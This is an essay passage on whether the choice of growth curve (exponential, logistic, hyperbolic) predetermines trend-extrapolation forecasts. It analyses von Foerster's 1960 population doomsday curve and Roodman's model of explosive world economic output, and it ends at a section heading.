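# Does the choice of growth curve assume the conclusion? Circularity in forecasts of technological progress

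## How the choice of curve can fix a forecast

To forecast a quantity by trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits a curve to its past values and reads the curve at later dates. Demographers have done this with national populations, economists with world output and energy analysts with solar power, and since 2025 AI researchers have done it with the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The forecaster has to choose a type of curve before fitting it, and that choice can affect the forecast more than the data do. In 1960, three researchers fitted world population with a type of curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, and the fit put that date in November 2026.

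Critics call such a forecast circular because, they say, the forecaster chose a curve that already implied an explosion (or, in other cases, a plateau) and then presented that outcome as a finding. Forecasters answer that everyone who extrapolates has to assume something, and that later data can expose a bad assumption. Each side is right about some forecasts. To judge a particular forecast, we need to know what the forecaster assumed by choosing that curve.

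Forecasting with a growth curve takes two steps. The forecaster first chooses a functional form, which is a type of curve with adjustable parameters, such as a growth rate or a ceiling. A computer then fits the curve by finding the parameter values that bring it closest to the data. Most of the visible rigour is in the fitting, which produces the error bars. But the error bars are calculated on the assumption that the chosen form is correct. Suppose someone fits an exponential curve and gets a growth rate of 7 percent a year, plus or minus half a percentage point. That range allows for a true rate of 6.8 percent, but not for the possibility that growth is about to stop.

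### Three growth laws

Write $y$ for the quantity, $t$ for time and $dy/dt$ for the speed at which $y$ grows. The exponential law is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ky.$$

On an exponential curve, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year however large it gets, so its doubling time is constant. At a growth rate of $k$, the doubling time is about $0.69/k$, or roughly ten years at 7 percent.

The logistic law adds a brake:

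$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ky\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling. While $y$ is a tiny fraction of $K$, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When $y$ reaches half of $K$, the percentage growth rate has dropped to half of $k$. This is the inflection point, where the S-shaped curve stops steepening. It then flattens, approaching $K$ but never reaching it.

The hyperbolic law has an accelerator in place of the brake:

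$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ky^{1+b}, \qquad b > 0.$$

The percentage growth rate is now $ky^b$, which rises as $y$ rises. With $b = 1$, each doubling of $y$ doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite stretch of time. Starting from a value $y_0$ at time zero, the curve reaches infinity at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{b\,k\,y_0^{\,b}}.$$

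In the formula, $k y_0^b$ is the growth rate at the start. If $b = 1$, a quantity that starts out growing at 2 percent a year reaches infinity in 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and the total never passes 50. If $b = 0.1$, it reaches infinity in 500 years, and each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the last. Over a short record, that curve is hard to tell from an exponential, even though it still reaches infinity at a finite date.

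| Form (with $k$ above 0) | Percentage growth rate | What no parameter values can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | Any change in the doubling time |
| Logistic, finite $K$ | Falls towards zero | A value above $K$, or a growth rate that rises |
| Hyperbolic, $b$ above 0 | Rises with $y$ | A slowdown, or any value at all after $t^*$ |

The exponential is a limiting case of both the logistic and the hyperbolic laws. As $K$ grows without bound, the bracket in the logistic law goes to 1. As $b$ shrinks to zero, $y^{1+b}$ becomes $y$ and $t^*$ goes to infinity. Statisticians call models related in this way nested, and nesting lets a forecaster avoid some of the circularity. Someone fitting a hyperbolic law can also allow $b$ to be zero or negative. A negative $b$ describes growth whose percentage rate falls as the quantity gets larger, though the quantity never hits a ceiling.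 The fit can then return acceleration, steady growth or slowdown, whereas a fit restricted to positive $b$ can return only acceleration. A reader who sees only the finished curve cannot tell whether $b$ was restricted.

### How noise hides a ceiling

Suppose that some technology does follow a logistic curve and has so far reached a fraction $p$ of its ceiling. How far has it fallen below the exponential that it seemed to be on at the start? The logistic law has the solution $y = K/(1 + Ae^{-kt})$, where $A$ is a constant that depends on the starting value. Early on, that is very nearly the exponential $(K/A)e^{kt}$. Dividing the exponential by the logistic gives $1 + e^{kt}/A$, and since $p = y/K$, a line of algebra turns this into

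$$\frac{\text{exponential}}{\text{logistic}} = \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

At 10 percent of the ceiling, the exponential is too high by a factor of 1.11. At 25 percent the factor is 1.33, and at 50 percent, the inflection point, it is 2. Measurement noise about as large as the gap between the two curves hides the ceiling.

The forecaster's position is worse than these figures suggest, because they assume that the early growth rate is known exactly. In practice, the fitting program can lower the rate a little, so that an exponential fits much more closely even as growth slows. For a logistic curve observed from 1 percent to 25 percent of its ceiling, an exponential with a growth rate 8 percent lower than the true early rate stays within about 5 percent of the curve. If the observations run to the inflection point, the best exponential still stays within about 15 percent. Errors of 10 percent on each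 of a dozen data points would hide the 5 percent discrepancy. But if both curves are extended beyond the 25 percent mark by the length of the observed period, the logistic reaches 92 percent of its ceiling and the exponential reaches about six and a half times that ceiling.

The same limit appears in biology. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) derives it for models of a growing radius. Far below the maximum, the logistic solution reduces to an exponential that does not contain the maximum, so early observations cannot determine it. In the paper's simulated data, 22 observations from the first five days carry noticeably less information about the parameters than a series running to day 21. Adding more early points is a poor remedy. Cook, in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, found that fits to data from the left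 of the inflection point may fail or give very wide error estimates, and he would rather have a few points spread along the curve than many bunched at one end.

An excellent fit to past data can hide this problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a study of S-shaped curves across several disciplines, reports that they often fit past data impressively but forecast poorly unless the data already run from before the inflection point to after it. By then the inflection point, which is the most interesting thing to forecast, has already passed.

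*Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of the field, warns that a fitted logistic curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure permits, and that larger errors in the data make this bias worse. It recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling, usually by giving more weight to recent points. That may well be sensible, but the correction comes from experience, and a forecaster who follows it has made a second choice that the data did not dictate. The survey also describes lookup tables that give the uncertainty of a logistic fit from the share of the curve covered, the error per point and the desired confidence level, but these help only a forecaster who already knows that the curve is logistic.

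Often nobody knows how growth will slow. The forum post *why sigmoids are so hard to predict* treats the brake on growth as the unknown, and compares curves that start from the same value with the same slope but slow down according to different rules. One brake strengthens gradually and gives a ceiling of 2. Another stays at zero until the quantity reaches one third, then strengthens sharply and gives a ceiling of two thirds. With no brake, growth is exponential and has no ceiling. Until the late brake engages, its curve is identical to the exponential, so nobody could distinguish the two even with perfect measurements. When they diverge, the quantity is already halfway to its ceiling.

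### Adoption curves and the 100 percent limit

Studies of how a technology spreads often use a cumulative probability distribution, which has a built-in ceiling that is easy to overlook. Such a distribution gives, for each date, the probability that some event has happened by then. In an adoption study the event is a purchase, and the curve gives the share of eventual buyers who have bought. A probability cannot exceed 100 percent, so every cumulative distribution levels off. Examples include the logistic curve with its ceiling set to 100 percent, the error-function curve, which comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the Bass curve from marketing research.

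To forecast the number of buyers, the analyst multiplies the distribution by a total market size, which may be a known figure or another parameter to fit. The forecast will plateau in either case. The analyst can use the fit to estimate when the plateau will occur and perhaps how high it will be. If the analyst then concludes that adoption "will saturate", that conclusion came from the choice of a probability distribution.

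Assuming a limit is sometimes harmless. The share of households with a telephone cannot, by definition, exceed 100 percent, although it may level off well below that if some households never want one. The number of telephones per household has no such limit, nor does the number of calls. An analyst who uses the same curve for either of these is assuming that demand will level off, which needs evidence.

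Even if growth has a ceiling, the choice of S-curve affects the estimate of how high it is. The logistic curve reaches its inflection point, where growth is fastest, at half its ceiling. The Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-curve that slows more gradually, reaches it at about 37 percent. If yearly sales peak just as the user count passes 50 million, the logistic implies an eventual 100 million users and the Gompertz about 136 million.

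### Circular, underdetermined and tested forecasts

People use "circular" for several complaints that deserve different answers.

A forecast is circular, in the strict sense, when its conclusion follows from the chosen curve whatever values the data give the parameters. One can check this by asking whether any parameter values the forecaster was willing to accept would have led to a different conclusion. A logistic with a finite ceiling levels off for every value of $k$ and $K$, a growing quantity always reaches infinity under a hyperbolic law with positive $b$, and exponential growth never slows down. The data may still help estimate the height of the plateau or the date of the singularity, but they are not evidence that either will occur.

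A forecast is underdetermined when several types of curve fit the data about equally well but give different forecasts. The logistic curve observed up to a quarter of its ceiling is an example. The problem is in the evidence, and a forecaster can disclose it fully by showing all the curves that fit. Better measurements may help, as may outside knowledge of the process, such as the number of households that could ever buy the product. Showing one curve with error bars does not help, because the error bars leave out the disagreement between types of curve, which is usually the larger part of the uncertainty.

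A forecast has a tested form when that form has already made predictions that could have failed. Someone fixed the type of curve, fitted it to the data available at the time, and compared its predictions with later data. How useful this test is depends on whether rival forms would have predicted something different. Suppose a technology following a logistic curve is at 5 percent of its ceiling when the forecaster stops fitting, and the test runs until it reaches 10 percent. The quantity doubles, but an exponential that starts from the right value and keeps the early growth rate is off by less than 6 percent at the end. Both the exponential and the logistic pass, so the test barely distinguishes them.

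These labels apply to particular conclusions, and a single fitted curve can lead to conclusions of every kind. For example, an exponential fitted to twenty years of data may have an excellent record behind its forecast for next year. Its forecast for thirty years out is probably underdetermined, since a logistic with a distant ceiling would fit the data as well. The claim that the doubling time will stay constant is circular if the only evidence for it is the fitted curve's constant doubling time. Showing that this claim is circular does not discredit the forecast for next year.

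### Goodman's problem

Defenders of trend forecasts can fairly reply that nobody could extrapolate anything without some assumption about form. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, say January 1, 2036, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The same emeralds thus support both the forecast that those first examined from that date on will be green and the forecast that they will be blue, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer the first. Growth curves raise the same problem, because "exponential until the end of 2030, then flat" fits every observation to date exactly as well as "exponential" does.

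Every forecast needs an assumption, so if that were enough to make a forecast circular, the word would not distinguish one forecast from another. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, reads Goodman as holding that David Hume's older problem, how to justify inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, has no answer that is really possible and needs none. The remaining task is to say which regularities should be projected into the future. Goodman's answer was entrenchment, which favors "green" over "grue" because people have successfully projected "green" many times and have no such history with "grue".

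Another answer is to take the simplest curve that fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry describes a tradition that defends simplicity as a principle prior to all evidence, and links this to the view that only such a principle can get around underdetermination. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues instead that an appeal to simplicity is only as good as the background knowledge behind it in a given field. Sober seems to be right about growth curves. The exponential has fewer parameters than the logistic, but for anything made of matter it is certainly false in the long run. To justify using it over a given period, a forecaster needs to know that the limits are still far off, and counting parameters can't establish that.

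The reply from Goodman answers the blanket charge of circularity, but it does not justify any particular forecast, because the need for some assumption is no reason to accept a specific one. A forecaster who writes "if the doubling time stays constant, the level in 2030 will be such-and-such" states the assumption openly and is not arguing in a circle. It is circular, however, to fit an exponential and then cite the fitted curve as evidence that growth is not slowing, since an exponential has a constant growth rate whatever the data. Entrenchment also suggests that a forecaster could better support the choice of curve with a record of how the same form has performed when projected forward in similar cases, counting failures as well as successes.

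### What a held-out test measures

Forecasters build such a record without waiting decades by fitting the curve to part of the data and scoring it on the rest, but what they learn depends on which part they hold back.

Suppose forecasters test a curve on data points held out at random. A missing value for 2019 then sits between known values for 2018 and 2020, and any smooth curve that fits those neighbours will pass close to it. The exponential and the logistic both do well, and the test does not address their disagreement about 2040. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes this as changing the task from forecasting to filling in missing values. To test a forecast, forecasters must hold out points from the end of the series. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) calls fitting to the first part of the series and testing on the last arguably the most common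 approach. A stricter version, often called time series cross-validation, repeats the test from successive cut-off dates so that the result does not depend on one lucky or unlucky year.

*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* cites work in which ordinary cross-validation, which splits the data at random, gave better results in some scenarios than a single test at the end of the series. This is plausible, since one short final stretch is a small sample. The paper also cites a recommendation to use cross-validation in contiguous blocks, but for stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A growth trend is not stationary, and the dispute is about whether its behaviour is about to change.

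The same caution applies to two standard tools for choosing between models. Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, scores a model by how probable it makes the data used in the fit, with a penalty for each parameter. Cross-validation scores a model on points left out of the fit, averaged over many ways of leaving points out. Both guard against overfitting, in which a curve has so much freedom that it fits the noise. *Cross validation for model selection* (2022) recommends cross-validation widely for ecology and demonstrates it on allometric growth models, which relate the size of one part of an organism to the size of another or of the whole. Cross-validation suits these models because the next animal will usually fall within the range of sizes already measured. A technology forecast for 2040 extends the curve beyond the measured years, where neither tool tests it.

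Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, observe that AIC is based on an estimate of in-sample error, which is not the relevant error for extrapolation, and they propose replacement criteria. If a forecaster reports that "the exponential had the better AIC", this means only that an extra parameter did not improve the fit enough to justify including it. The result would be the same if growth had a ceiling but had not yet begun to slow.

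Testing a curve on the latest period answers this objection only for forecasts no longer than that period. If a forecaster fits a curve to data up to 2015 and scores it on the following ten years, the result is evidence about forecasts ten years ahead. Applying it to forecasts forty years ahead is a further extrapolation. The test also works only once. A forecaster who tries six forms, scores them all on the same ten years and publishes the winner has used those years to choose the curve, so they are no longer held-out data and another fair test requires new observations.

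## The 1960 population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who made the 1960 population forecast, worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. None of them was a demographer. Von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. On November 4, 1960 they published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and their best-fitting hyperbola was

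$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ the calendar year. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles each time half of the remaining years go by. The authors put the error on the date at 5.5 years either way. Their curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 percent.

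### Why they expected growth to speed up

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, which leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors accepted this for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which compete for limited food. But people can communicate and form coalitions. Using game theory, they argued that cooperation turns a contest of everyone against everyone into a two-player game between humanity and nature. A larger coalition may play that game better, so births would outnumber deaths by a wider margin as the population grew. They therefore modeled the growth rate as a power of the population and fitted that power to the data. The result was almost exactly 1, meaning that doubling the population would roughly double its growth rate.

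That argument supports a growth rate that rises with population, but it gives no reason for the rise to continue forever. Suppose the growth rate rose with the number of people and levelled off at 3 percent a year. Cooperation would still speed up growth, as the paper argues, but the population would never reach infinity at a finite date.

The choice of a hyperbolic law guaranteed a doomsday, and the data determined only the year. The data did show, independently of that choice, that the population's growth rate had risen over two millennia, so no exponential curve could have fit the record.

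Even the year was less certain than the error bar suggests. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent rises to 1.17. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes an earlier analysis of data up to 2000 that tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found matching exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The effects of a later date and a larger exponent largely cancel out over the years on record.

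"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" supported its forecast with a sort of hindcast. It calculated that, with the population evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. All three would have been using the same curve, so none of them could have found that there was no doomsday. The paper also said that it extrapolated only 4 percent beyond its last observation. That is true in years since Christ, but in population doublings, the two thousand years of data covered about five, and the curve fits infinitely many into the remaining 68 years.

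Extended backwards, the curve reaches a population of one, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago. Pielke (2026) points out in *Doomsday Friday* that this is roughly eight times the age that astronomers gave the universe in 1960. The 1960 paper treats the result as funny and concedes that its assumption about communication loses some of its meaning so far back. It shows less concern that the assumption might also fail in the future.

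### Thirty years of good predictions

Pielke calculates the curve's values for 1990 and 2020, and the same formula gives the values for 1975 and 2000. The table's recorded population for 1975, 3.97 billion, comes from Al Bayan's *لماذا حدد علماء في 1960 الـ13 من نوفمبر 2026 لنهاية العالم؟*. The other recorded figures are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Error of the curve | Yearly growth on the curve |
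|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 10 percent too low | 1.9 percent |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5 percent too low | 2.7 percent |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 11 percent too high | 3.7 percent |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | More than three times too high | 14 percent |

For about three decades, the curve was a respectable forecast. The economist Javier Birchenall wrote in *Science* in October 2026 that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections" (quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity*, 2026). In the 1960s and 1970s, demographers kept forecasting too few people, and the curve was also too low, but by less. International Business Times UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that it was still more accurate than many of their projections in the 1980s.

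The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), dates the curve's failure to around 1993, when population began to fall below it. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still above the curve in 1994. The difference hardly matters, because actual population crosses the curve in the mid-1990s and a slightly different population count shifts the crossing by a year or so.

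The growth rate showed that the curve was wrong much earlier than the population totals did. According to Al Bayan, the rate peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963 and had dropped to about 0.9 percent by 2023. The curve required a rate of about 1.5 percent in 1963 and a higher one every year after that. So the central claim, that growth speeds up as population rises, began to fail within three years of publication. The totals took another three decades to show this because the population had started out above the curve and was growing faster than the curve required. By 1980, the population was 445 million above the curve, according to Al Bayan's figures, and the curve had to close that gap before the totals could show that it was too steep.

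A forecast of constant growth would have done as well through 1990. At 2 percent a year, the 3 billion people of 1960 become about 5.4 billion in 1990, closer to the actual total than the hyperbola's 5.0 billion. By 2020 the constant-growth forecast reaches about 9.8 billion, a quarter too high, while the hyperbola reaches 26.6 billion. Thirty years of accurate totals were therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two curves, and the hyperbola's population less than doubled in that time.

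### The fall in births

A population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate (migration cancels out for the world as a whole). In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, attributes the acceleration of recent centuries mainly to falling mortality, especially among children. Once few children die, further declines in child mortality can add little to growth. The growth rate has a maximum because the death rate cannot go below zero and biology limits how many children women can have, but the hyperbolic law includes no such limit. The curve required the population to grow by 14 percent in 2020. Even if nobody had died, that would have taken 140 births per thousand people, or more than one birth that year for every four women and girls of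 any age.

Growth never came near that maximum, because people started having fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to MacEachern. International Business Times UK's *End of the World Prediction* lists the usual explanations for the decline, including easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities. Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two children.

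The 1960 paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. According to the paper, this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half, and one suggested method is heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The birth rate has since fallen by about that much without any worldwide control mechanism, although population still grows because death rates have fallen too. The paper's theory covers how cooperation helps people survive, but not how people might choose to have fewer children when they expect those children to survive.

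### The critics and the authors' intentions

Robertson, Bond and colleagues, in *Doomsday* (1961), and other correspondents argued with the three authors in *Science* the following March. MacEachern reports that mathematicians and demographers wrote letters calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that the authors stood by both the mathematics and the conclusion. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Harold Dorn, who predicted in *Science* two years after the paper that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The growth rate proved him right almost immediately, but the population totals, which most people checked, did not do so until the 1990s.

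Demographers also objected that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This shows that the curve must fail at some point, but it rules out only the end of the curve. The doubling time doesn't drop below nine months until about the middle of 2025, when the curve already gives some 120 billion people, so the objection doesn't rule out the curve's figure of 26.6 billion for 2020. The limit on births that Ediev describes rules out far more of the curve.

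It is unclear how much of this the authors believed. November 13, a Friday in 2026, was von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko calls the choice of day a joke. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but its error of five and a half years is too large to identify a particular day. Tiroler Tageszeitung recalls that *Time* magazine reported, soon after publication, that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and wanted a striking way to show where rapid growth leads. But MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. His papers show that he wrote a withering reply to one letter, then had to revise his reply hurriedly when he learned that the letter was itself a joke.

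According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity on the given date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". This conditional claim isn't circular, and it is compatible with what happened, since population stopped growing that way. But the paper also concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace with population for at least three more generations. It supports this conclusion with the small error of the fit, which measures only how well the curve matches the past.

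### The verdicts of 2026

Commentators writing around the date itself judged the mathematics less harshly than the letter writers of 1961 did. Birchenall, whom Tiroler Tageszeitung also quotes, says the model correctly described faster-than-exponential growth but wrongly treated a passing demographic change as a timeless law. He calculates that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic trends would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000. He applies the same caution to forecasts about technology and AI, where rapid progress may be real but will not necessarily accelerate forever.

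He also warns against making the opposite mistake with today's low birth rates. If the whole world shrank at Japan's rate of natural decrease, 0.77 percent a year, it would be empty on May 5, 3108, he writes, and he does not expect that either. (Even this parody depends on the choice of curve. A constant percentage decline never reaches zero, and at 0.77 percent about two million people would still be alive in 3108.)

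Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who studies population, told Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", and nobody at the time could have known that growth was about to peak. Ediev thinks the curve could never have worked as a long-range forecast, given the limits on births. But he thinks its fit to the centuries after 1600 may reflect a real feedback in which more people produced more knowledge, which kept more people alive.

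### From a singularity to a peak in 2030

Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the population record with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds a hyperbola only between about 1700 and 2000, with its singularity in 2030. He links its start to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale burning of fossil fuels. Before 1700, the data fit a much slower curve that begins as an exponential, gradually turns hyperbolic, and reaches infinity in 3130. This undermines the claim about Elizabeth I, because someone with Yakovenko's population figures up to 1700 and his curve for that period would have missed 2026 by about eleven centuries.

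After 2000 the data leave the hyperbola too. Yakovenko deals with this by adding a cutoff, which stops the denominator from reaching zero. Near the peak, his curve is approximately

$$N(t) = \frac{2.63 \times 10^{11}}{\sqrt{(2030 - t)^2 + 32^2}}.$$

Far from 2030, the 32 makes little difference and the curve nearly matches the old hyperbola. In 2030 the denominator reaches its lowest value, 32, and the population peaks at about 8.23 billion. It then falls along a mirror image of its rise, to 5.82 billion by 2062.

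The new forecast replaces infinity with a peak, but it has the same weakness as the old one. With this cutoff, any nonzero width gives a peak at the date of the former singularity, followed by a decline as steep as the growth before it. The height and width were estimated from the data, but the decline, which has yet to happen, follows from the choice of cutoff.

Yakovenko tests one alternative, a curve by the physicist Sergei Kapitza in which a cutoff on the speed of growth makes population level off. On that curve, the yearly increase in people should be greatest at the singularity, but it had already peaked by the time of Kapitza's last paper in 2013, too early for a singularity in 2030. This is fair evidence against Kapitza's curve, but not against a slower rise to a later peak, such as the United Nations projection of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, which Pielke cites. The 2030 date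 also depends partly on Yakovenko's own cutoff. He reports that singularities in 2040 and 2050 fit decently up to 2000, but rejects them because his cutoff cannot then match the later data.

Recent population figures already cast doubt on the new curve. Pielke gives the United Nations estimate for 2026 as about 8.3 billion, above the maximum of 8.23 billion that Yakovenko expects in 2030. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank data, which run slightly lower. But his own starting point is 8.062 billion in 2023, and at that year's growth rate of 0.9 percent, the population would pass his maximum in less than three years.

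## World output since 10,000 BCE and the forecast of explosive growth

World population stopped following the 1960 curve because people had fewer children, but the world economy kept growing by about 3 percent a year or more. Economic output therefore looked like a better place to search for a law of accelerating growth. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman searched for one in twelve thousand years of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He wrote the paper at the foundation Open Philanthropy and posted it again as a preprint in May 2026. In half of the futures his fitted model generates, output reaches infinity by 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output, and much of the paper discusses what such a result could mean.

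### Twelve thousand years of estimates

The series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people living at a subsistence level of $400 a year. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Population figures up to 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Before 1500, Maddison gives world income estimates only for the years 1 and 1000. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population, so for most of its length the series reflects little more than population.

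He gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. After 1950 he preferred one value per decade, because short swings in yearly figures can hide a long-run tendency to accelerate. That leaves 36 values, with 35 intervals between them.

### A family of curves that includes slowdown

Von Foerster's equation made the growth rate a power of the population. Roodman keeps that term and adds a constant drift and a random shock:

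$$dY = \left(sY^{1+B} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW$$

Here $Y$ is gross world product and $dY$ is its change over a very short time $dt$. The parameter $s$ measures how much output people reinvest in future production and how effective that reinvestment is, while $\delta$, which is usually negative, represents depreciation. $dW$ is a random shock, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the shocks. Without shocks, the percentage growth rate is $sY^B + \delta$.

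When $s$ is positive, growth is explosive if $B$ is positive, exponential if $B$ is zero and slowing if $B$ is negative, as with the exponent $b$ in the hyperbolic law. Depreciation, represented by a negative $\delta$, changes this slightly. A positive $B$ then gives explosive growth only if reinvestment exceeds depreciation, and a negative $B$ makes output level off where the two are equal. The equation gives the logistic curve when $B$ is 1, $\delta$ is positive and $s$ is negative, though a negative $s$ makes little sense as investment.

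The same family of curves thus includes exponential growth and slowdown as well as explosion, and fitting it to the data could have produced any of the three. Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so the estimate is eleven standard errors above zero. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. He also fitted a version restricted to constant growth, and a statistical test decisively rejected it.

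So the finding that growth accelerated is not circular, and few dispute it. In Roodman's series, output grew by about 0.005 percent a year from 10,000 to 5000 BCE and by 3.5 percent a year in the 2010s, and no constant rate could fit both. But nesting only keeps a forecaster from neglecting alternatives inside the family. This family excludes a history in which growth stepped up once or twice and then stopped accelerating, because $s$, $B$ and $\delta$ keep the same values for all twelve millennia.

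### Near-certain explosion

Starting from the output of 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a probability of about 1 in $10^{69}$ that output never explodes, although he had hoped that adding randomness would make explosion possible but not inevitable. Bad luck in the model mostly delays the explosion. To avoid it altogether, the economy would have to shrink to a tiny fraction of its size in 10,000 BCE, small enough for depreciation to exceed reinvestment.

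The same equation fitted to world population shows why this near-certainty deserves little weight. Roodman used population data up to 2019, when the growth rate was half what it had been at its peak half a century earlier. The estimate of $B$ was still 0.56, the median year for population to become infinite was 2175, and the chance of no explosion was below 1 in $10^{82}$. Roodman considers the model less suitable for population because it leaves out the economy. But the estimate for output is formed in the same way. Millennia of acceleration determine $B$, and a few decades of slower growth cannot make it negative.

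The median explosion date for output has a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. That range reflects only how imprecisely the data determine the median. It leaves out the spread of simulated futures around the median and the chance that the equation is wrong. Changing the data moves the date considerably:

| Data used in the fit | $B$ | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE to 2019, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
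| The same, with yearly values after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE to 2019, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE to 2019, yearly values after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's series, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

The economist De Long estimated early incomes differently and added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. The median forecast date from his series has already passed. I think a comparison within the preferred series is more telling, because adding nineteen years of data pushed its median date back by sixteen years.

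### The industrial revolution and recent decades

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account, describes 10,000 simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BCE. Actual output stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is a fairly weak test, because the model's parameters were estimated from the same data and the simulated histories differ enormously. In a sample of twenty, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE and others have still not exploded by 5000 CE.

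Roodman also ran a harder test by fitting the model only to data before a given date and comparing the next observation with the model's predictions. With data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the previous observation. The four values since 1990 were all low, at around the 25th percentile according to Nicholas Joseph, who summarised the work for the Alignment Newsletter. If the model were right, these percentiles would be scattered at random. Joseph objects that a good model may miss once but should not repeatedly miss in the same direction.

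The size of the recent misses is easier to see in growth rates. The middle column below gives the growth rate that the fitted equation predicts, without shocks, from recorded output at the start of each period. The last column gives the average growth rate in Roodman's data, continuously compounded.

| Period | Growth rate from the equation | Recorded growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6 percent | 0.8 percent |
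| 1870–1913 | 0.7 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9 percent | 3.8 percent |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 percent | 3.5 percent |

For 2019, the equation gives a growth rate of about 7 percent, more than twice the actual rate. Since 1950, output has grown nearly fourteenfold while its growth rate has gradually fallen, so data from these decades alone would suggest a $B$ of zero or slightly less.

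A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points a year for nine years is still around the 25th percentile because the model's random shocks are so large. To keep the equation solvable, Roodman tied the size of the shocks to the strength of the acceleration, so shocks to the growth rate get larger as output rises. At 2019's level of output, the fitted values imply that growth typically varies by about 10 percentage points from one year to the next, but actual yearly growth since 1950 has stayed between about −1 and 7 percent. Roodman acknowledges that the fixed link may misstate how random economic history has been. With shocks of a realistic size, recent decades would count much more heavily against the model.

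### Weak evidence before 1700

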